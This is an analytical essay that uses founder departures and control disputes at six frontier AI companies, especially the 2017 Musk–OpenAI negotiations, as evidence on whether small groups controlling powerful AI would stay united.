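# Internal splits at frontier AI companies as evidence on small-group cohesion

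## The companies, their founders and what cohesion means

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are at or near the highest capability of their time. Most of the well-known ones began with a handful of founders who announced a common mission, and most of those founding teams have since lost members, fought over control or produced a rival. Their histories bear on whether a few people would stay united if they came to control very powerful AI.

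Nobody has seen this happen, so the evidence has to come from groups that resemble the imagined one. Founding teams are about the nearest match. They are small, with between three and twelve people in the cases below. They declared a mission at the start, so observers can compare their later conduct with it. Many of the founders also believed that their technology might decide a great deal for everyone else. OpenAI called artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ) "the most significant technology ever created by humans" on an early mission page. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his company's founding belief in similar words, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

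Some founders had considered the small-group problem. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* records Elon Musk's 2015 argument for spreading AI widely so that no "small set of individuals" could hold "AI superpower". The founders resemble such a group only partly, because they could quit and find other well-paid work, and all of them were subject to courts and governments.

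Whether such groups hold together matters most to people outside them. If they tend to split, employees, shareholders, governments and the public gain a crude check on them, because someone may leave and talk, a losing faction may look for allies outside, or a competitor may appear. If they tend to hold together, outsiders need checks that work against a united group, and they need them in place beforehand. A split is not automatically good for outsiders, though. Two factions that each hold powerful AI and fear each other could be worse than one, and a group of seven can shrink to one person without letting anyone else in.

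### Six companies

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind, with the stated aim of solving intelligence. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. *Thinking Machines Lab* (Veeravalli, 2026) gives the purchase price as $500 million. DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own, so a parent company has had final control for most of DeepMind's history.

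OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. It named nine founding researchers and engineers and two co-chairs, Sam Altman and Musk. All eleven count as founders here. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and kept it under the non-profit's control. The directors of this type of for-profit company must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

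Anthropic was founded in 2021. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists seven co-founders, all formerly at OpenAI: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that the company describes Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021, as "often referred to as a co-founder", but this report counts only the seven. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026.

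Musk and eleven others launched xAI in July 2023. Its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (The Tech Portal, 2026). The company began as a Nevada benefit corporation, dropped that status by 2024, and became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in early 2026.

Safe Superintelligence has the narrowest mission of the six. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, founded it as a for-profit company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build one product, a safe AI far beyond human ability, and to sell nothing before it was finished.

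Thinking Machines Lab is the youngest of these companies. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation with Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, all of whom had also worked at OpenAI. Veeravalli lists its stated priorities as helping people adapt AI to their own needs, building strong foundations for more capable models, and open science. Its first product was a service for adapting models that others had trained, so it is a borderline frontier company, included here mainly because of its founders.

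These six companies are not independent cases. Their founder lists contain 42 names but only 39 people, because Musk, Sutskever and Schulman each appear twice, and people who had been involved with OpenAI started or helped start four of the other five companies. Any effect that OpenAI's early years had on people's readiness to leave would therefore extend to most of the sample.

The legal forms also warrant some caution. Anthropic's prospectus, as Financial Express quotes it, commits the company to balancing "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders", the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its specific public purpose. Delaware's statute does not fix how much weight each one gets. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the people the public benefit is supposed to reach, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2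 million worth if that is less. The form therefore gives founders legal protection to put their purpose ahead of profit, but gives outsiders very little power to hold them to it. It also does nothing to make the founders agree on what the purpose requires.

### Staying, liking and working at the same thing

Journalists already look to founding teams for signs of strength or weakness. The Straits Times wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's core seven had "stayed united" for five years (*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The Tech Portal wrote in February that xAI "keeps bleeding executives". Both remarks are based on who is still on the staff, which is the easiest part of cohesion to see from outside but not all of it.

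Cohesion here means the degree to which members of a group stay in it and act together. A team can keep every founder and still be unable to decide anything, or lose half of them and act together afterwards. A split is a departure, removal or attempted removal that results from conflict inside the leading group. A founder leaving because of illness or to do something else is ordinary turnover.

Social psychologists have studied cohesion since 1950, when Leon Festinger defined a group's cohesiveness as the net effect of all the forces that keep its members from leaving. He, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back traced those forces to members liking each other, caring about the task or taking pride in belonging. Later researchers mostly combined these sources and measured cohesiveness inconsistently. A 1989 review re-examined studies that an earlier author had compared and found that no two had measured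 it in exactly the same way.

Mullen and Copper (1995) did the most to separate the strands of cohesion, in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, a US Army research note whose journal version had appeared the year before. In this meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, they combined 66 separate tests from 49 papers, covering 8,702 people, and found that more cohesive groups performed slightly better. The average correlation was .248, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in performance. The correlation was much stronger for sports teams (.537) than for military groups (.229) or the remaining real groups (.198), where a company would presumably fall. It was also stronger in smaller groups. The real groups had 3 to 20 members, a range that includes every founding team above.

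More usefully, Mullen and Copper examined which component of cohesion predicted larger effects. For each test that allowed it, they scored how far its measure of cohesion reflected liking (social cohesion), commitment to the task (task cohesion) and group pride, then separated each component's contribution from the other two. In studies that measured cohesion in existing or assembled groups, a greater emphasis on task commitment predicted larger effects (.199), while liking (.043) and pride (-.039) made no detectable difference. In laboratory studies that tried to create cohesion, task commitment was again the strongest predictor (.234), though that result fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

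The finding that task cohesion predicts performance better than social cohesion has held up reasonably well in later work, but the claim that liking and pride count for nothing has not. Beal and colleagues (2003), in *Cohesion and performance in groups*, redid the analysis with newer methods and found that task commitment, liking and pride were all associated with performance. They also found a stronger link where members' work was more interdependent, a difference the earlier analysis had looked for and not found. A larger meta-analysis from 2021, *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, pooled 195 results with a total sample of 12,023. Task cohesion again predicted performance better than social cohesion did, and pride mattered more than expected. The same analysis found that measures of what teams do predict performance better than measures of how members feel, which is a decent reason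 to discount founders' warm words about each other.

Cohesion in a successful company may be partly a result of its success. Seven of the studies that Mullen and Copper pooled measured groups at two or more points, between 9 and 270 days apart. Cohesion at the first point predicted later performance with a correlation of .246, but performance at the first point predicted later cohesion at .505. The researchers urged caution with these figures, which come from few studies and a disputed technique. Still, the figures suggest that any happy founding team may be happy because its company is doing well. Anthropic's market value reached around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times. People may well stay together because of success like that, in which case their cohesion tells an observer little about what they would do if the company did badly.

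These studies measured output, mostly over weeks or months, and none measured whether a group survives a fight over who is in charge. They are useful here for their vocabulary and for one warning, that commitment to the task can also break a group. A founder who joined for the mission and thinks the others have abandoned it has a reason to leave, while one who stays mainly for the company of friends may tolerate a change of direction.

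### Exit, voice and the people a leader needs

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what people do in that position. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things through argument, complaint or organised pressure, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes a member put off exit and try voice for longer than the immediate prospects would justify.

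When leaving is easy, discontented members tend to leave early, and the organisation loses the people who would have argued hardest. But a credible threat to leave can also make others listen. Much therefore depends on a member's exit option, meaning what they can expect after leaving, such as a job at a rival or funding for a new company. AI founders have had exceptionally good exit options, so a founder's decision to stay is stronger evidence of cohesion than it would be if they had nowhere to go. A departure may reflect an attractive outside offer more than any quarrel.

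Hirschman's scheme deals with the discontented member, so the leader's side needs another term. A winning coalition is the set of people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Other people's unhappiness matters little, at least directly. Political scientists developed the idea for governments and have built formal models on it, but it fits a company well enough. If a board can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, the winning coalition includes enough directors to prevent that. It may also include people with no vote, such as engineers whom the company could not replace or an investor who supplies the computers. The people with formal power may differ from those the leader actually depends on, and people may not know whose support the leader needs until there is a fight.

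### One standard for the cases

A departure is evidence of fragility when it follows from conflict. The evidence is stronger if the founder gave up money, status or a say in the technology by leaving, and stronger still if the founder took colleagues along or started a competitor. An attempt to remove someone is also evidence, even if it fails, because the group has already stopped acting together. A resignation with a friendly note and no known dispute counts for little either way. Such notes are polite by convention, so the lack of a public dispute is only weak evidence that there was none.

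When founders stay together through years of rising valuations, that is weak evidence that their cohesion will last, because it shows only that they can share good fortune. Much stronger evidence would be a team that disagreed about something serious while its members had attractive offers elsewhere, but kept those members and still made decisions with them. If they stayed because they would forfeit shares by leaving, that would show retention rather than cohesion, and it would last only as long as the shares were worth having.

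When several founders leave and the leader keeps full control, the founding team is fragile but the leader's control is durable, perhaps more so than before. Each company therefore needs separate assessments of what happened to the founding group and who held power afterwards.

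## How often founding teams break up

Of the 42 positions on the six founding teams, 24 were empty by the start of December 2026. Anthropic still had all seven of its founders, while only Musk remained of xAI's twelve.

| Company and launch | Founders named | Founders remaining | Departures and destinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, September 2010 | 3 | 2 (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg) | Mustafa Suleyman, December 2019, to Google |
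| OpenAI, December 2015 | 11 | 3 (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba) | Pamela Vagata, 2016, to Stripe; Trevor Blackwell, about 2017, unclear; Vicki Cheung, about 2017, to Lyft; Andrej Karpathy, June 2017, to Tesla (back in February 2023, left again in February 2024, then founded Eureka Labs); Elon Musk, February 2018, to his other companies; Durk Kingma, 2018, to Google; Ilya Sutskever, May 2024, to Safe Superintelligence; John Schulman, August 2024, to Anthropic |
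| Anthropic, early 2021 | 7 | 7 | None |
| xAI, July 2023 | 12 | 1 (Musk) | Kyle Kosic, 2024, to OpenAI; Christian Szegedy, February 2025, to Morph; Igor Babuschkin, August 2025, to his own AI safety fund; Greg Yang, January 2026, stepped back through illness; Tony Wu, 9 February 2026, none announced; Jimmy Ba, 10 February 2026, none announced; Toby Pohlen, February or March 2026, unclear; Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, February or March 2026, to Epochal; Manuel Kroiss, March 2026, to Epochal; Ross Nordeen, 27 March 2026, unclear |
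| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | 3 | 2 (Sutskever, Daniel Levy) | Daniel Gross, June 2025, to Meta |
| Thinking Machines Lab, February 2025 | 6 | 3 (Mira Murati, Schulman, Lilian Weng) | Andrew Tulloch, October 2025, to Meta; Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, January 2026, to OpenAI |

The most recent evidence is on Anthropic. Its seven founders jointly held their special voting share when the company listed on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*, published after the company filed to go public, also lists Tom Brown as chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan as chief science officer and Christopher Olah as a member of the technical staff. Some founders have changed jobs without leaving. Sam McCandlish stayed on as chief architect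 after an outsider replaced him as chief technology officer in October 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

The counts for DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines come from reports dated January 2026 or earlier, so they could miss later exits. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) is the main source for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

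### Conflicting dates and disputed lists

News reports differ by a day on when two xAI co-founders, Wu and Ba, announced their exits. Arroyo (2026), writing for Bloomberg, places Wu's post on a Monday and Ba's on the Tuesday, which were 9 and 10 February. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) dates the announcements 10 and 11 February, and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) also gives 10 February for Wu. Bloomberg's dates are preferable because they refer to the posts themselves, while the later ones may be the days on which the other outlets published.

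Pohlen, Dai and Zhang must have left xAI between 11 February, when Arroyo counted all three as still there, and mid-March, when The Next Web had only Kroiss and Nordeen remaining. The last two exits, Kroiss's and Nordeen's, rest on press reports, but Kroiss's is now beyond doubt. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, that he, Dai and Zhang had launched Epochal, a company that trains AI to forecast events. These three left xAI but ended up together, so a founding team can break up while a smaller group within it stays together.

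Other founders moved more than once. Kosic went from OpenAI to Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's start-up for AI that understands the physical world, according to The Decoder's *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI*. Babuschkin later launched River AI, which works on personalised AI, with other former xAI and Tesla employees, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ заглянет в прошлое интернета, чтобы предвидеть будущее*, which draws on Bloomberg.

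Eight of OpenAI's eleven founders have left, but this count depends on two choices. The first is to include the co-chairs, Altman and Musk; without them, the count is seven out of nine. The second is to count Zaremba as remaining. He moved in March 2026 to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company (Business Today, 2026). The Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba would run its work on AI resilience, which means preparing society for the risks of more capable AI. He still works for the wider organisation, but a stricter reader could count him as a departure, making it nine out of eleven. Brockman was still OpenAI's president in September, overseeing product and computing infrastructure, according to CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*. He and Altman were out of the company for five days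 in November 2023, too short to count as a departure here.

Kahn and Goldman distinguish Thinking Machines' official co-founders from a wider "founding team" that included Sam Schoenholz, who went to OpenAI with Zoph and Metz. Counting him with the co-founders, four of the seven have left. Zoph counts as a departure even though the company says it dismissed him.

Hindsight could distort Anthropic's list of founders the most. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to the two Amodeis "together with our five other co-founders", a total of seven that leaves out Benjamin Mann. Adding him would make the record slightly better, with eight founders and no departures. The bigger worry is that a company settles such a list years later, when someone who left early might no longer seem like a founder. There is no sign that this happened at Anthropic, and Observer was already counting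 seven in 2025. OpenAI and xAI published their lists on the day they launched, and the names stayed on them even after people left.

### From counts to yearly rates

Simply counting departures makes young companies look too stable, because their founders have had less time to leave. The departure rate corrects for this by dividing the number of founder departures by founder-years, the total years that all founders spent at the company. Two founders who each stay five years contribute ten founder-years, as do ten founders who each stay one year.

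Anthropic's seven founders have each been at the company for about 5.9 years, or about 41 founder-years in total. Observer dates the founding to February 2021, which would make it 5.8 years each and still about 41 in total. None of the founders has left, so the observed departure rate is zero, but their underlying tendency to leave could be higher and the team may have been lucky.

A simple model shows how lucky. Suppose that every founder has the same constant rate of leaving, *r*, and that one founder's exit has no effect on the others. The chance of seeing no departures in *T* founder-years is then

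*P*(no departures) = *e*^(−*rT*),

where *e* is about 2.718. At a true rate of 10% a year, *rT* is 0.10 × 41, or 4.1, and *e*^(−4.1) is about 2%. A team with that tendency would very rarely look like Anthropic's. To find the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably open, statisticians usually set the probability at 5% and solve for *r*. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, the answer is 3/41, or about 7% a year. This is the 95% upper bound. With Mann on the list it falls to just over 6%.

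If the true departure rate is well below 7% a year, it is unremarkable that all of Anthropic's founders have stayed. At 3% a year, a team like theirs would stay complete about 29% of the time, even if its members were as likely to leave as other founders.

OpenAI's three remaining founders account for 33 founder-years, and the eight who left account for about 27. Eight departures in about 60 founder-years is a rate of 13% a year. Some early exits can be dated only to the year, but moving three of them by six months changes the rate by less than half a percentage point. The 95% range under the simple model is much wider, about 6% to 26%. Either counting Zaremba as gone or treating Karpathy's return and second exit as a separate stay would raise the rate to 15%.

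xAI had eleven departures in about 29 founder-years, a rate of 38% a year. Excluding Musk, because the company was his and he recruited the other founders, raises the rate to 43%. A rate of 38% a year corresponds to a chance of about 32% that any one founder leaves within twelve months. The chance is lower than the rate because founders who have already left cannot leave again.

DeepMind has lost one founder in about 41 founder-years, a rate of 2.4% per founder-year. Anthropic has lost none in almost the same number of founder-years, but a difference of one departure is too small to show that its founders are uniquely loyal. Assuming no later exits, the rate is 17% for Safe Superintelligence and 38% for Thinking Machines, but these figures are based on only about 6 and 8 founder-years. Safe Superintelligence's rate would be zero if Gross had turned down Meta.

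Together, the six teams lost 24 founders in about 185 founder-years, or 13% a year. This average is not very informative, since removing xAI alone lowers it to 8%.

### Founders do not leave one at a time

The model assumes that departures are independent, and at xAI they plainly were not. Before 9 February 2026, the company had lost four founders in about 28 founder-years, a rate of 14% a year, close to OpenAI's. Then the remaining seven besides Musk left in under seven weeks, just after SpaceX bought the company. At the earlier rate, the expected number of exits in that time was about 0.14. The Next Web called the departures "not ordinary startup attrition", which is true of those weeks, but it is much less clear that it is true of the two and a half years before them. Yang's exit, one of the first four, followed a diagnosis of Lyme disease and is not evidence of a split.

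OpenAI's departures were also clustered. Six of the eight happened by the end of 2018, at a rate of about 24% a year. Nobody on the founding list left for good in the next five years, and then Sutskever and Schulman left within four months of each other in 2024. The rate since 2018 is about 6% a year, so the overall figure of 13% doesn't describe either period.

Dependence weakens the evidence from Anthropic as well. If its seven founders would only ever leave as a block, the data would cover one team observed for 5.9 years, not seven people observed for a combined 41 years, and the upper bound would be 3/5.9, or about 51% a year. At a true rate of 10% a year, such a team would have stayed complete 55% of the time. The real position is somewhere between this extreme and full independence, and nobody knows where. Founders who share a mission, a history and voting control probably influence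 each other's decisions a good deal, so the 7% bound is too low. How much too low depends on whether one departure would set off others, which can't be learned from a team that no founder has left.

The choice of cases also biases the test. Anthropic and xAI attract attention because one kept all its founders and the other kept almost none, and testing a record picked for being extreme understates how likely it was to arise by chance. If six teams each had 41 founder-years and a true departure rate of 10% a year, the chance that at least one would lose nobody is about 10%, compared with about 2% for a single team. With forty such teams, it would be about 50%.

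The average also depends on which companies are counted. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto each started with three founders and kept all of them at least into 2025. Including both companies would lower the average to about 11.5%. Including Inflection AI would raise it again, because two of its three founders, Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, left for Microsoft in 2024, two years after starting the company.

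### Ordinary start-ups and ordinary employees

A rate of 13% sounds high for people who have just announced a shared mission. It is hard to say whether it is high for a start-up, because researchers have mostly measured something slightly different.

The best-known figures come from Noam Wasserman's "The Founder's Dilemma" (2008), which covered 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and only 40% still were in the fourth year. That is a rate of about 23% a year over the first three years, but it measures how often founders lost the top job, not how often they left. Some stayed in other roles, and co-founders who were never chief executive are not counted. By this measure the AI companies look stable, if anything, since Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Musk all remained in charge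 for more than three years.

In "Split Decisions" (2008), Wasserman and Matt Marx studied whole founding teams and found that each additional social tie between founders, such as a friendship or family relationship, was associated with a nearly 30% higher rate of founder departure. Teams of former co-workers were more stable. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI and include a brother and sister, so the findings don't give a clear prediction for them.

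Other research suggests that the average start-up is a poor comparison for AI companies. Warren Boeker and Rushi Karichalil (2002) found that founders left more often as their companies grew larger, and less often when they owned more of the company or sat on its board. Departures were also more common at companies growing very slowly or very fast than at those growing at a moderate rate. The well-known AI companies all grew fast, so one would expect them to lose more founders than the average start-up even if their founders got on equally well.

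Company-level figures need converting before they can be compared with the rates above. Carta, whose software keeps share registers for private companies, has published figures on co-founder separations. Such data are most naturally presented as the share of companies that have lost at least one founder, which rises with team size even if individual founders are no more likely to leave. At a constant hazard rate of 10% a year per founder, a pair has an 18% chance of losing someone in the first year, while a team of eleven has a 67% chance. Most start-ups have only two or three founders, so OpenAI or xAI would be almost certain to lose a co-founder over several years at a departure rate that would leave many pairs intact.

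Employees at the same companies are a closer match on pay, outside offers and working conditions. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in its 2025 report on tech talent that two-year retention was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Those figures imply yearly departure rates of about 11% for Anthropic, 12% for DeepMind, 20% for OpenAI and 22% for Meta. The retention figures are estimates rather than company records, and they predate the upheavals of 2026.

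OpenAI's founders have left at 13% a year, more slowly than its staff, partly because the staff figure covers people's first two years and the founder figure covers eleven. After two years, OpenAI still had roughly seven of its eleven founders, or 64%, about the same share as for its later employees. At Anthropic, seven ordinary employees would have about a 21% chance of all staying for two years, so it is unremarkable that all seven founders did. At the staff rate of 11% a year, the simple model gives the founders only a 1% chance of all staying for the full 5.9 years. However, founders hold far larger stakes than employees and have more reason to stay.

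These comparisons do not establish that AI founding teams break up faster than comparable teams. The AI teams' average of 13% is below the rate at which Wasserman's founders lost the top job and within the range for staff at the AI companies. None of the start-up studies matches the AI teams on size, growth and outside offers. The data do support a difference between AI companies. xAI lost founders at a higher rate than any of these benchmarks, and Anthropic has lost fewer than its staff turnover would suggest, though the Anthropic result is weaker if its founders' decisions depend on each other.

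Early stability was also a poor guide to whether founders would stay. In July 2025, two years after its launch, xAI still had ten of its twelve founders (83%), slightly better than SignalFire's retention estimate for employees at Anthropic. Eight months later, Musk was the only founder left.

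## Disputes over who would hold final control

Of the eight founders who have left OpenAI, Musk left the largest written record. He and the other founders agreed on OpenAI's purpose and on the main danger, that one person or company would end up controlling AGI. In 2017 they fell out over who would have final control of OpenAI.

Their emails are available in two overlapping collections. OpenAI (2024) published a selection with its own commentary, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on an online forum, adds emails from the court documents, including some that are unflattering to everyone involved.

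### A charity that needed billions

From the start, the founders expected a few people to have the final say. In June 2015 Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use it when the answer was not obvious. Musk agreed. He already feared control by one person, and wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

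By mid-2017 Sutskever had concluded that progress depended mostly on the size of the largest experiment a lab could run. On 12 July he told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. This would cost up to $12 million upfront and another $5–6 million to run over the next year, and spending would then have to grow exponentially. He thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He also thought computers might be fast enough in perhaps four years, and that finding the right algorithm might then take two to four more.

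A non-profit living on donations could not easily raise that kind of money. Brockman reported the next day that Musk thought a non-profit had been the right structure at the start but might not be any longer, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit in November 2015. On 11 August 2017 an OpenAI system beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

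### Musk's terms

The negotiations took about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, spoke to Brockman and Sutskever in late August and sent Musk a summary of their concerns, which *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces. They would accept him having near-full control at first if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. But they seemed to insist on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Power had to be spread more widely after two or three years, whatever happened to the people involved. The timing fits Sutskever's July forecast, since Musk would have given up control well before anyone expected AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage the two men to start their own company.

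He kept negotiating anyway. Messages between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September describe him as fairly immovable on owning 50% to 60% of the equity. On 13 September he emailed Sutskever a proposal for the board in which the first-round investors, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors and the holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or, more probably, 16 members. With 16, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with.

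This was a serious offer to give up control. Musk wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose". But his email said that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven that would take six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could stop the board from growing, and his majority would have lasted until his own appointees chose to end it. The email was a sketch by someone who said he was very tired, and lawyers might have changed the rule, but as written it could not have reassured anyone who feared that Musk would hold on to power.

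Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., to house the new business.

### The message of 20 September

Sutskever and Brockman were close to a final commitment when they changed their minds. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He said they had kept quiet about several concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

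Their main objection was that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this control, but they no longer believed he would give it up. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. Musk had also argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. In Hirschman's terms, they expected the threat of exit to stop working just when they would need it.

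In the same message, Sutskever and Brockman were nearly as critical of Altman, who also wanted to be chief executive. They didn't understand why the title mattered so much to him and noted that his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions.

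Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would not fund it again until they had firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit, but Zilis reported that privately he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and would take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. At that point it was far from obvious that the group would split with Musk on one side and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman on the other.

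### Tesla and Musk's exit

In October Musk asked for two more seats on the non-profit's board. He also asked Sutskever and Brockman to promise to stay for a time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They never accepted, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which quotes at length from Brockman's private journal. In an entry of 6 November, Brockman ranked a for-profit with an appropriate control structure first, a well-funded non-profit second, and quitting to do their own thing third. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". They considered removing Musk from the board but did not, partly because Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong.

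Musk was by then arguing that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, his car company, which would immediately give it a budget of a billion dollars. The merger would have solved OpenAI's funding problem by giving Musk control. According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman ranked Tesla below even the non-profit in his journal.

The financial argument for the merger was reasonable. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018 that he could see no other way to reach Google's scale of capital within a decade. Musk told the others the same day that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman and said he agreed with it. On 20 February he said goodbye to the staff and told them he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

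OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 with a cap on investors' returns and Altman as chief executive. The non-profit's board controlled it, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake. This gave final authority, at least formally, to the board rather than to any one founder.

### Why a promise to share power was not enough

The founders' shared belief about AGI made the quarrel harder to settle. In most companies, a co-founder who dislikes the chief executive's decisions can leave, sell shares or wait for a better successor. None of these would help much if the decision was what to do with a technology that might shape everyone's future. The more decisive the founders expected AGI to be, the more harm they would expect from misjudging the person in charge, and the less they could accept even a small risk of doing so.

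A compromise in which one person leads now and shares power later is hard to rely on, because leaders promise to share power when they need the others and have to keep the promise when they may not. In the 2026 trial over the dispute, Altman testified that he had worked with many start-ups and that leaders rarely gave up power over a successful one (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Even a sincere promise lapses if the leader dies before keeping it. When the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control on his death, he said that he hadn't thought about it much but that maybe it should pass to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

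A promise from Musk might have worked in August. Sutskever and Brockman were then ready to accept his temporary control under an ironclad agreement, so they must have thought that some agreements would hold. Altman testified that Musk was unwilling to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. If so, the talks failed partly because Musk would not give the guarantee they had asked for. But Sutskever and Brockman's position also hardened in September. They wrote that they had not seriously considered "the implications of success" before, because it seemed hubristic, and when they did, they put much less faith in their ability to restrain him.

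### Equity and titles

A more cynical reading, with much to support it, is that four ambitious men argued about shares and job titles and presented it as concern for humanity. Brockman was inclined to split the equity equally, although Zilis thought that Brockman and Sutskever would settle for stakes somewhat above a tenth of Musk's. Two of the four wanted the same job. Altman testified that he was frustrated because Musk's proposed split did not reflect the others' work. By OpenAI's account, Musk told them that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Start-up founders often fight over control too, without any talk of dictatorship.

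A better price should have settled the dispute if equity had been the obstacle. Brockman testified that equity mattered but that Musk's desire for control was the issue they could not solve, according to a court report in Piedmont Exedra. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since he was a defendant and his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. The September message is better evidence because he and Sutskever wrote it years before any lawsuit and lost their largest donor by sending it. In it they offered to give up their equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, if that would let them work with Musk.

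Nobody tested that offer, because Musk ended the talks. The same message also contains the best evidence that the dispute was mainly about equity and titles. They had gone weeks without pressing the question of control because they "thought that our equity is good enough", and a better offer might have kept them quiet for longer. Equity and titles probably explain most of the bad feeling, but fear of Musk's control explains why the two of them refused to sign a good deal.

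### Musk v. Altman

In 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm. His main claims were breach of charitable trust (misuse of what he had given to a charity) and unjust enrichment. He asked the court to reverse the conversion to a for-profit business, remove Altman and Brockman, and order a payment that The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts at up to $134 billion. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026.

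In Musk's account, he defended OpenAI's original mission and the others betrayed it. He testified that he had given about $38 million, that his share of any for-profit venture should have reflected his role as the biggest backer, and that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks. In his court filing, he argued that he wanted any new entity to support the non-profit's mission and that the others hid their plans from him. Brockman's journal gives some support to Musk's account. On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit, just without him. He added that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it.

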